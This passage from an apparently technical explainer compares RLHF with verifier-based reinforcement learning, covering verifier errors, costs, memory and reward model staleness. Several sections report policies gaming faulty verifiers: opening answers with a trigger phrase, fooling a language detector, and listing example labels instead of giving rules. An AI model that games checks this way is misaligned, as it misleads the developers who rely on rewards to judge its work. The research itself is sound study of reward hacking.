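GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers then becomes $(1-a-b)/\sigma$. If three in eight answers are correct, as in the prime-number example, the errors reduce the gap by 14%, from 2.07 to 1.78. If nine in ten are correct, they reduce it by 40%, from 3.33 to 2.01. The reduction is larger on easy prompts because almost every answer should earn the same reward, so a few mistaken rejections add a lot of variance.

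A KL penalty makes the loss permanent, because the errors shrink the reward but not the penalty. In the plain objective, this has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 1/0.84, a 19% increase, so the best policy is closer to the reference model than it would be without errors. The analysis by Rad and colleagues predicts that, without a penalty, random errors slow learning but don't change its final result.

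One experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems without a KL penalty, randomly flipping unit-test verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems on the first attempt.

| Wrong answers accepted ($a$) | Correct answers rejected ($b$) | $1-a-b$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
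| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction changes where the formula predicts. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so it is unclear whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up. With signal strength at 0.3 in both cases, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones.

Other experiments suggest that the loss can be hard to recover. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that in runs on school mathematics, a gap in accuracy remained even with many more rollouts per prompt. More rollouts are not the same as more training steps, so this doesn't refute the theory, but it shows that extra computing may not make up for a poor verifier. Tolerance also varies by model. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions and a Qwen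 model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the flips. A Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

A developer who knows $a$ and $b$ can invert the formula. Cai and colleagues derive a corrected reward, $(r-a)/(1-a-b)$, whose average is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. With the numbers above, an accepted answer earns 1.17 and a rejected one −0.02. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this rescaling, so the correction has to be applied after normalisation. A second method needs only $b$, which the researchers estimate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that the rules rejected. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected rules with real verifiers. *Noise-corrected GRPO (2025)* takes a similar approach and likewise assumes that, for a given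 question, the chance of a checking error depends only on whether the answer is correct.

### Errors that depend on the form of the answer

That assumption is weak because a checking program doesn't make errors at random. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a test suite accepts the same wrong programs every time they appear. If an error depends on something the policy controls, such as a phrase or a format, training changes how often the error occurs, so $a$ and $b$ are no longer constants.

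Suppose a faulty verifier accepts every correct answer and also any answer that contains a certain phrase. If 2% of wrong answers contain the phrase at the start, $a$ is initially only 0.02. But wrong answers earn 1 with the phrase and 0 without it, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every answer contains it, $a$ is 1, $1-a-b$ is 0, and the reward no longer carries any information about correctness.

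Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors of this kind in an otherwise perfect verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training with a clean verifier raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. When the verifier also accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy improved and then stalled. The policy opened its responses with "Certainly!" and usually went on to do the sum properly, but once nearly every response earned the reward, it had little left to learn from. When the trigger was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero. Responses with that word tended to contain made-up code and an invented output, so rewarding the word also rewarded a bad way of doing arithmetic.

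The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much its errors would reduce the policy's accuracy. In one set of runs, the verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the correct value. Accepting only those on one side halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but the policy ended up less accurate, probably because it learned to consistently overshoot or undershoot.

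Rejecting correct answers because of their form did much less harm. Even when the verifier rejected every response in English, training was slow at first but then recovered. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other model learned to fool the language detector. By the same logic, a policy should soon learn to leave out a full stop that makes the verifier reject its answers. But if the verifier rejects all correct answers on some topic, the policy gets no useful signal there.

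Egashira and colleagues chose the errors for their experiment, and real verifiers err in messier ways. But Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. The run in which a policy learned to submit "{" also fits this pattern. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop (2025)*, which studies models that grade themselves, reports that errors linked to the policy's own behaviour do more damage than independent errors at the same rate.

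This is an argument for answer-matching rules in mathematics, despite the correct answers they reject. It also means a rising reward is weak evidence of progress. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no amount of data from the training run alone can show which accepted answers are wrong, because the rewards would be the same if every accepted answer were correct. Finding out requires checking some of the accepted answers separately.

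### Which tasks have cheap, exact checks

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists tasks whose results can be checked: mathematics with a known answer, code with tests, formal proofs, factual questions that a database can settle, and games with a winner. Of these, formal proofs have the strictest check. A proof assistant such as Lean verifies every step, but a valid proof can still be a wrong answer if the formal statement doesn't match the original problem. At the other extreme, Kyars calls writing "extremely unverifiable" in the online textbook *What is RLVR?*. Many everyday requests, like the one about Paris, are in between, because code can check only part of what makes an answer good.

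Even an exact check of the final answer gives little information about how the policy reached it. A response can pass with faulty reasoning, like the one that got to 77 by counting 9 as a prime. A blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question also earns the full reward a quarter of the time. These cases count as verifier errors only if the developer wants to reward sound reasoning and not just correct answers. They are then false positives, and an answer check alone can't remove them. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the reliability of the reasoning separately from the correctness of the answer.

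The difference matters most when a shortcut is easier than the intended method. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which a model must give a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples. The verifier checks only whether the response gets those labels right. Models trained with verifiable rewards often listed each example's label instead of giving a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

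## What each method costs in labels, memory and computing time

Before reinforcement learning starts, RLHF needs preference labels and a reward model, and RLVR needs tasks that a program can check. Each training step then takes computing time to generate rollouts, score them and update the weights. Scoring usually takes the least, so the choice of algorithm and the length of the answers often affect the total computing time more than the source of the reward does.

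### Costs before training

The main one-off expense in RLHF is people's time. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reported thousands of labeller hours for a dataset of about 65,000 comparisons, or a few minutes per comparison. At an illustrative five minutes per comparison and 30 dollars an hour, each comparison costs 2.50 dollars and 65,000 cost about 160,000 dollars. Long answers take longer to read, and answers that only a doctor or a programmer can judge need more expensive labellers. Collecting labels during training can reduce the number needed, and each extra label tends to help less than the one before.

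Fitting a reward model to the labels takes comparatively little computing time. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For an 8-billion-parameter model, one pass over 65,000 pairs of 500-token answers takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. An A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, could do that in about seven hours at 40% of its peak speed.

The reward model can then score any number of rollouts, which matters because training uses so many. Li, Li and colleagues (*Unlocking the Critic*, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 800 steps, during which an answer-matching verifier scored 563,200 rollouts. Human judgments at 2.50 dollars each would have cost 1.4 million dollars. The verifier needed only one reference answer for each of about 17,000 problems.

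Language models can also replace people as labellers. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) write in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that this makes labels much cheaper and gives comparable performance.

A language model can write checking rules for prompts that have no single right answer. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RLVRR. For each prompt, GPT-4o-mini lists the points that a good answer should cover and picks keywords for each point from a reference answer. It also writes short Python functions that check style, such as length and formatting. During training, a program computes a content score from the keywords and a style score from the functions, and the reward is their average.

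For each point, the program lists the keywords in the reference and in the rollout, in order of appearance. It finds the longest sequence that occurs in the same order in both lists and divides its length by the length of the longer list. Suppose a reference answer on regaining enthusiasm for a career has the keywords "mentor", "side project" and "sabbatical", and a rollout has "mentor", "sabbatical", "side project" and "side project". The longest shared sequence has two keywords and the longer list has four, so the score is 0.5. Repeating a keyword therefore lowers the score. When the researchers instead rewarded the percentage of keywords present, the policy wrote very long answers to include more of them. It averaged 17.8 on five benchmarks, compared with 31.1 for the full method.

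Jiang and colleagues estimate that the model calls to build the rules for 10,000 prompts cost $21.36. The policy also did better with these rules than with the top-scoring Skywork reward model, which gave an average score of 28.8. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference answers, and the related model GPT-4.1-mini judged four of the five benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from imitating a style that the judge scores highly. On the fifth benchmark, which a program marks, the policy still scored higher with the rules, by 37.7 to 32.8.

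Tasks for a verifier vary much more in price. Mathematics problems often come with published answers. A coding task needs tests, and an agent task needs an environment, which is a working copy of the software, files or website the policy will act on, along with a way to check the result. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that current agent training uses about a million environments. A million environments would cost $10 million at $10 each and $1 billion at $1,000 each. An environment also stops being useful for training once the policy succeeds at it every time.

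In some fields, a verifier removes the need to produce solutions in advance. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, taught a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write plans for problems such as stacking blocks. Supervised training required a planning program to solve 40,000 problems first, while reinforcement learning only required a validator to check the policy's plans, which takes much less computation than finding them. But each pass through the problems took roughly five times as long with reinforcement learning and used two GPUs instead of one, because the policy had to write several plans for each problem. The model needed fewer passes to reach its best accuracy, but no less time overall. Training with a reward model would have required the same rollouts, so most of the extra time comes from reinforcement learning rather than the verifier.

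### Memory

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. A frozen model needs 2 bytes per parameter for its weights. A model in training needs 16 by Li and colleagues' accounting, typically 2 for the weights, 2 for the gradients (which give the direction in which to change each weight), 4 for a more precise copy of the weights, and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser keeps.

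The policy and the critic are both in training, so they need 16 bytes per parameter each. The reference model and the reward model are frozen and need 2 each. If every network has 7 billion parameters, the totals are:

| Set-up | Bytes per parameter | Total for 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | 16 + 16 + 2 + 2 = 36 | 252 GB |
| PPO with a verifier | 16 + 16 + 2 = 34 | 238 GB |
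| GRPO with a reward model | 16 + 2 + 2 = 20 | 140 GB |
| GRPO with a verifier | 16 + 2 = 18 | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a verifier and no reference model | 16 | 112 GB |

Dropping the critic saves 112 GB of memory, eight times as much as dropping a reward model of the same size. Some software stores gradients in 4 bytes, which raises the memory needed for a model in training to 18 bytes per parameter and makes the difference larger.

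Replacing the reward model with a verifier accounts for only 14 GB of the 140 GB difference between the top and bottom rows. Removing the critic saves 112 GB, and removing the reference model saves the other 14 GB. Training on preference data does not always require a reward model or critic either. DPO uses only a policy and a reference model, so it needs 126 GB, the same as GRPO with a verifier.

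In practice the networks often differ in size. Jiang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter policy, so the reward model took 16 GB and the policy 48 GB. For the largest InstructGPT model, the same calculation gives 12 GB for the reward model and 2,800 GB for the policy.

The table also leaves out memory that depends on the length of the answers. To write an answer, the policy stores intermediate results for all the text so far, and an update needs intermediate results from every layer. Li and colleagues measured part of this by freezing the critic of their 4-billion-parameter model, spread over eight GPUs. The accounting predicts a saving of 7.0 GB per GPU, but peak memory fell by 9.4 GB. They attribute the difference to the intermediate results that the critic no longer had to store.

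### Time per training step

The same experiment shows where the time goes in PPO with a verifier. At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 128 mathematics problems, with a limit of 5,120 tokens per answer. There was no reference model. A typical step took 582 seconds on eight A100s:

| Part of the step | Median time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Writing the rollouts | 181 |
| Computing their probabilities under the policy | 43 |
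| Running the critic on them | 38 |
| Updating the policy | 160 |
| Updating the critic | 151 |
| Computing advantages and copying weights | 6 |

The critic takes 189 seconds, about a third of the step. The listed parts add up to 579 seconds, so the answer-matching program can't have added much time.

A reward model of the same size should take about 38 seconds to score the rollouts, because it would process each one once, as the critic does when it makes its predictions. That would add 7% to the time for this PPO step, or 10% to the roughly 393 seconds the step would take without a critic. Scoring is quick because a network can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, whereas the policy has to generate them one at a time.

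Jiang and colleagues directly measured how much time scoring adds by training a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on several kinds of reward. A training step took 121.6 seconds when the rewards were random numbers, which take no time to compute. Their keyword and style rules added 0.71% to that time, and the 8-billion-parameter reward model added 8.28%, or about ten seconds. Some of those ten seconds may have been spent generating text, because the policy tended to write longer answers when it trained on the reward model. A language model that graded answers against a checklist added 6.05%, but it ran on the servers of another company, which charges for each call.

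A reward model adds much less computing time than a critic of similar size. GRPO drops the critic but needs several answers to each prompt, while PPO can learn from one. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, PPO already used eight answers per problem, so switching to GRPO would not have required more.

The researchers' own proposal reuses the critic from the original run without training it further. They corrected its predictions for a bias towards short answers, set a threshold that turned each prediction into a pass or a fail, and used the result as the reward in place of the verifier. Steps took 421 seconds instead of 582, and almost all the time saved came from no longer updating the critic. The policy averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% when it trained on the verifier.

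Using a frozen critic moves computing time from the training steps to the preparation. A 300-step run took 281 GPU-hours with the frozen critic and 388 with ordinary PPO, a saving of 107. (A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.) Producing the critic had taken 901 GPU-hours of training, but the same training also produced the starting policy for every run. If it had produced only the critic, the total saving would have exceeded those 901 GPU-hours after nine runs.

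### Slow checks and long rollouts

Scoring can also take up most of a training step. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write long factual answers. One language model compared each answer with a list of facts that the researchers had checked in advance. Another split the answer into separate claims, and a third estimated how likely each claim was to be true. On 16 H100 GPUs, the policy took 35 seconds to write the rollouts, the scorers took 127 seconds and the rest of the step took 50 seconds.

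This was the fast version. With FActScore, an existing method that looks up evidence for each claim, scoring took 1,056 seconds of a 1,141-second step. In a separate test, FActScore made about 52 searches per answer and its language models processed about 56,000 tokens, while the new method made no searches and processed about 1,500 tokens. The new method needed 20 hours of preparation on four GPUs, but it saved about four GPU-hours per step, so it made up for the preparation after about 20 steps. Both methods rely on neural networks that write text, so they are much slower than a program that matches answers, even if a developer calls them verifiers.

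Programs can be slow too. Suppose checking a solution means building software and running its tests for 30 seconds, and the developer can run 64 checks at a time. Scoring 1,024 rollouts then takes 16 rounds, or eight minutes. This is almost as long as the whole PPO step in *Unlocking the Critic*, and about 13 times as long as a reward model of the policy's size would take. More processors would help, but if the update needs every score, it can't start until the slowest test has finished.

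Once a program's tests have run, extra arithmetic on the results takes almost no computing time or memory. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave programs partial credit for passing some of their tests, with more weight on tests that the policy rarely passed. This added less than 0.02% to the training time and used no extra GPU memory. These figures exclude running the tests, which an ordinary pass-or-fail reward also requires.

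Partial credit can reduce the number of wasted rollouts. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight answers in a group will fail 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and a pass-or-fail reward then gives GRPO no signal to learn from.

However, Wang and colleagues found that giving partial credit for the plain percentage of tests passed could produce worse results than pass-or-fail rewards. Most tests were easy, so the model could earn more by passing them reliably than by solving hard cases. In one dataset, more than 90% of the tests for a typical problem were ones the model already passed over 80% of the time. With their weighting, the policy solved up to 8.83 percentage points more problems on the first attempt than with the methods they compared it with.

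Long rollouts often take more computing time than slow checks. Jiang and colleagues limited answers to general requests to 1,024 tokens. In *Unlocking the Critic*, the limit for mathematics was five times higher and still cut off more than a quarter of the answers. An agent may also have to wait for a website to load or a program to finish before writing its next token. In a simple system, the whole batch waits for the slowest rollout. If 1,023 rollouts finish within two minutes and the last takes ten, most of the hardware sits idle for eight minutes. Developers can avoid this by updating the policy while slow rollouts continue, but those rollouts then come partly from an older policy, which causes sampler mismatch.

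One advantage of a neural scorer here is that it can judge unfinished answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half of the answers were incomplete, but the frozen critic still scored them. Over 300 steps, this run used 264 GPU-hours and averaged 47.6% on two mathematics competitions. PPO with the verifier and the same limit used 327 GPU-hours and averaged 46.6%. With the 5,120-token limit, PPO did slightly better than either, at 48.3%, but used 388 GPU-hours. The critic didn't help when the limit was 1,024 tokens. Fewer than 1% of answers were complete, and only 21% of the answers it passed were correct.

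In practice, RLVR often takes more computing time than training with a reward model, even though its scorer can take almost none, because developers use it for problems that need long reasoning or many actions, and sometimes for software with slow tests. A reward model would save the time spent on tests, but the policy would still have to generate the same long rollouts.

### Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining

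In 2022, reinforcement learning added little to the computing needed to train a model. Ouyang and colleagues reported that PPO training for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.)

Lambert compares three more recent models. Beam comes from the company Reflection and Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines.

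| Model | Pretraining, in GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, in GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 0.05 |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 |

DeepSeek's own breakdown supports the first row. It lists 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and 41,000 for R1, which together cost about $284,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The ratio for Inkling 2 Small is less certain because Thinking Machines reported how long pretraining took but not how many GPUs it used, so Lambert had to estimate that number.

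Beam trained on more than 100 million rollouts, using at most about four GPU-minutes per rollout, including the updates. The PPO run in *Unlocking the Critic* used about 4.5 GPU-seconds per rollout. Beam's GPUs are much newer, so the gap in computing per rollout is larger than the gap in GPU time. Beam is a far larger model, with 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token.

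The trend extends to whole companies. In a chart by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Lambert reproduces, pretraining falls from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

GPU-hours measure how long the hardware was in use, not how many arithmetic operations it did. Lambert warns that reinforcement learning's share of operations is smaller than its share of GPU-hours, because generating rollouts takes so much of the time. In *Unlocking the Critic*, the policy took 181 seconds to generate the rollouts and the critic took 38 seconds to read them, although generating and reading the same tokens take about the same number of operations in models of equal size. If Beam's GPUs did a third as many operations per hour in reinforcement learning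 as in pretraining, the ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining would be about 0.6 in operations, compared with 1.7 in GPU-hours.

These totals don't measure how much of the growth is due to verifiers. The hardware, the model and the amount of training all changed between DeepSeek-R1 and Beam, and a total for reinforcement learning can include runs with either kind of reward. The comparison by Jiang and colleagues is much smaller, but it used the same starting model, prompts and algorithm for each reward. Replacing the reward model with rules in that comparison shortened a step of just over two minutes by about nine seconds.

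## How the reward model and the policy depend on each other

A developer can buy preference labels once, fit one reward model to them and use it for a whole training run. But the policy changes during the run while the reward model stays the same, so the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's answers move away from those in the reward model's training data. The same reward model can also train one policy well and another badly. If the developer retrains the reward model on the policy's new answers, the policy influences its own future reward.

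### Why a reward model goes stale

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by multiplying its word count by a single coefficient. Readers prefer longer answers, but only up to 200 words. The starting policy writes between 50 and 150 words, so the longer answer usually wins and the best coefficient is positive. Training then pushes the policy to 300 words, where each extra word makes the answer worse but still raises its score.

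More labels on the old answers would not help, because people would still prefer the longer answer in a million more pairs of 50-to-150-word answers. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make the general argument in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. As the number of labels grows, the fitted reward model approaches the one that best predicts choices between the starting policy's answers, but training the current policy requires the one that best predicts choices between its own answers. The same weights would be best for both if the reward model could represent people's preferences exactly. Real reward models can't, so the best weights generally differ as soon as the policy has changed. Even unlimited labels and training may then fail to produce the best policy.

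Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how large the error can become. If the prompts stay the same, the reward model's average error on the current policy's answers is at most its root-mean-square error on the training answers, multiplied by

$$C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]}$$

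where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the training answers. (With many prompts, the bound uses the largest such value.) If the policy has not moved, $C$ is 1. If a prompt has two possible answers and training moves their probabilities from 50% each to 90% and 10%, $C$ is √(0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 1.28. An answer made up of a hundred independent choices that all shift this much has a $C$ of 1.28¹⁰⁰, or about 50 billion. At that point the bound is useless as a number, since the theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1. But it shows how quickly the guarantee disappears for long answers. A change in prompts between labelling and training multiplies the bound by a further factor, so a reward model can be out of date even before the policy moves.

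These are worst cases, and a frozen scorer can remain accurate in practice. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, turned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model into a judge that estimates the probability that a mathematical answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, froze it and used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps. On the 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training, the judge's probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 14.1 points for probabilities read from the original model's next-token predictions. The gap between the judge's rewards and actual correctness stayed stable throughout training.

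The run was short, and correctness is a more stable target than human preference. The researchers also work for the company that built the judge. Still, the result suggests that a scorer's accuracy depends on what it judges as well as on how far the policy has moved.

### Reweighting the old labels

The most direct remedy is to label some of the policy's new answers. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. They multiply the loss on each pair by an importance weight:

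$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely to produce each answer as the policy that wrote them, the pair counts nine times as much. The formula does not include the labeller's choice, because a person's preference between two texts should not depend on which policy wrote them. With enough data, minimising the weighted loss gives the reward model that best fits the current policy's answers.

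In the length example, the starting policy might have produced a few 250-word answers, and reweighting would make the pairs that include them count for more. If it produced none, reweighting could not supply the missing information.

Exact weights also vary too much to use on language models. If training makes every token in two 50-token summaries 10% more likely, the pair's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, so a handful of pairs can dominate the loss. The researchers therefore raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns 13,800 into 1.01. This stabilizes training but removes most of the correction.

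The researchers tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot requests. In place of people, they used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, known as a gold reward model, to label about 278,000 pairs from each starting policy and later to judge how often the trained policy's answers beat reference answers. They trained each policy in three stages, retraining the smaller reward model with new weights before the second and third.

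| Policy and task | Win rate with one reward model | Win rate with reweighted reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The largest policy used GRPO, and the others used PPO. The first row averages three runs, and each of the other rows reports a single run. Results were similar when GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the verdicts; the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, the two extra reward models lengthened training from 549 to 653 minutes.

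However, most of the gain may not come from the reweighting. At each stage, the researchers also replaced the KL penalty's reference model with the current policy, so the penalty no longer pulled the policy back toward its starting point. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, plain PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Updating the reference model without retraining the reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Updating the reference model therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. The rest could come from the weights or from switching to a newly trained reward model with slightly different errors. The published ablations don't include a run that retrained the reward model with equal weights, which would distinguish these two explanations.

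### The same reward model with different policies

High accuracy on a benchmark is not enough to make a reward model useful for training a particular policy. Malik and colleagues trained one policy, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model before any reinforcement learning, with PPO and 17 different reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests at the start. Three of the reward models were deliberately poor, because the researchers had trained them on reversed preferences. These are the results for the other 14:

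| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Average when picking the best of 16 answers | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tülu model, with prompts that match the PPO prompts (9 models) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on a Tülu model, with other prompts only (2 models) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct (3 models) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

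The last two columns use different sets of tests, so scores can be compared within each column but not between the two. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores but barely improved the policy. Among the nine matched models, the reward model's accuracy hardly affected the policy's performance. The one that scored 49.8 produced a policy averaging 60.2, and the one that scored 68.7 produced a policy averaging 59.8.

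Some of these reward models differed mainly in their starting model. With the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes, two reward models built on Tülu produced policies averaging 59.5 and 60.3, while one built on Llama 3.1 Instruct produced a policy averaging 56.4. Both starting models come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their post-training, so the mismatch is smaller than the names suggest. The gap remained when the researchers tried a weaker KL penalty with the Llama-based reward models.

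The Llama-based reward models were the best at picking one of 16 finished answers, even though those answers came from the same Tülu model that the policy started from. They could therefore rank the starting policy's answers well, and the problem appeared only when the policy trained on their scores. One possible reason is that they became less accurate as the policy changed. Another is that they give higher scores to writing that resembles their own base model's. Using 977 prompts and answers from eight language models, Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers from the model they were built on. The training experiment covers only one policy and doesn't show which explanation is right. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

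### Reward variance

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy slowly. Suppose the policy nearly always writes one of three answers, which the reward model scores 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the right order. The reward model gives much higher scores only to answers that the policy almost never writes. The policy then gains almost no reward by switching between its usual answers.

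Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{start}}}[\,r(x,y)\,]\big]\right)^{-1/3}$$

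where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. It applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score. The proof works because a low variance makes the gradient small and also prevents it from growing quickly later.

Two further theorems follow from this. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks nearly every pair of answers wrongly, provided that the inaccurate model gives a much higher score to at least one good answer. Which of two reward models is better can also depend on the starting policy, because variance depends on which answers a policy tends to produce. The proofs of these two theorems treat the probability of each whole answer as a separate adjustable number, which is far simpler than a neural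 network. All three theorems assume exact gradients, which real training estimates from samples.

The researchers therefore tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A gold reward model supplied the true scores. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They also made a version of the gold reward that kept its rankings but shrank the gaps between answers. These are five of the seven scorers:

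| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model trained only on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

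Training the policy on the gold reward with smaller gaps improved it much more slowly than training it on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on the reward models, and in some cases it fell.

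After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two. The negative correlation with accuracy does not mean that accuracy is harmful, since the researchers deliberately included a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance.

These runs used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of the others in its group but does not divide by the rewards' standard deviation. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo a uniform shrinking of the gaps between rewards, so the effect is probably weaker with GRPO.

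In the table, staleness also goes with low reward variance. The reward model trained only on the dataset's answers was the most accurate of the five on that dataset but the least accurate on the policy's answers, and its rewards for those answers varied least. Labelling the policy's own answers raised both accuracy and reward variance on them.

High variance alone is not enough either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies on four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between policies. The one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained on it gained the most training reward, but their gold reward did not rise to match.

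Verifiers are subject to the same limit. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a reward of 0 or 1 has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the policy is right half the time and about 0.01 when it is right 1% or 99% of the time. At 1% or 99%, all eight answers in a group of eight get the same reward 92% of the time, so GRPO usually gets no signal, however accurate the verifier is.

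### Collecting labels during training

If a reward model works best on answers like those in its training data, developers have good reason to keep labelling the policy's latest answers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of doing this at Google DeepMind, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and up to 200,000 prompts.

| Design | Who writes the answers to be labelled | When training happens |
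|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | After each round, restarting both networks and using all labels so far |
| Online | The current policy | Small updates to both networks after every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The current policy | As in the online design, but with more informative pairs |

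The last design finds informative pairs by adding 100 small networks to the reward model, each giving a slightly different score. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair where the networks' predictions of the preferred answer vary most. In one example, the task was to say whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

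All three alternatives beat the offline design. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline design's performance with 200,000. If each comparison cost $2.50, for example, labelling would cost less than $50,000 instead of $500,000.

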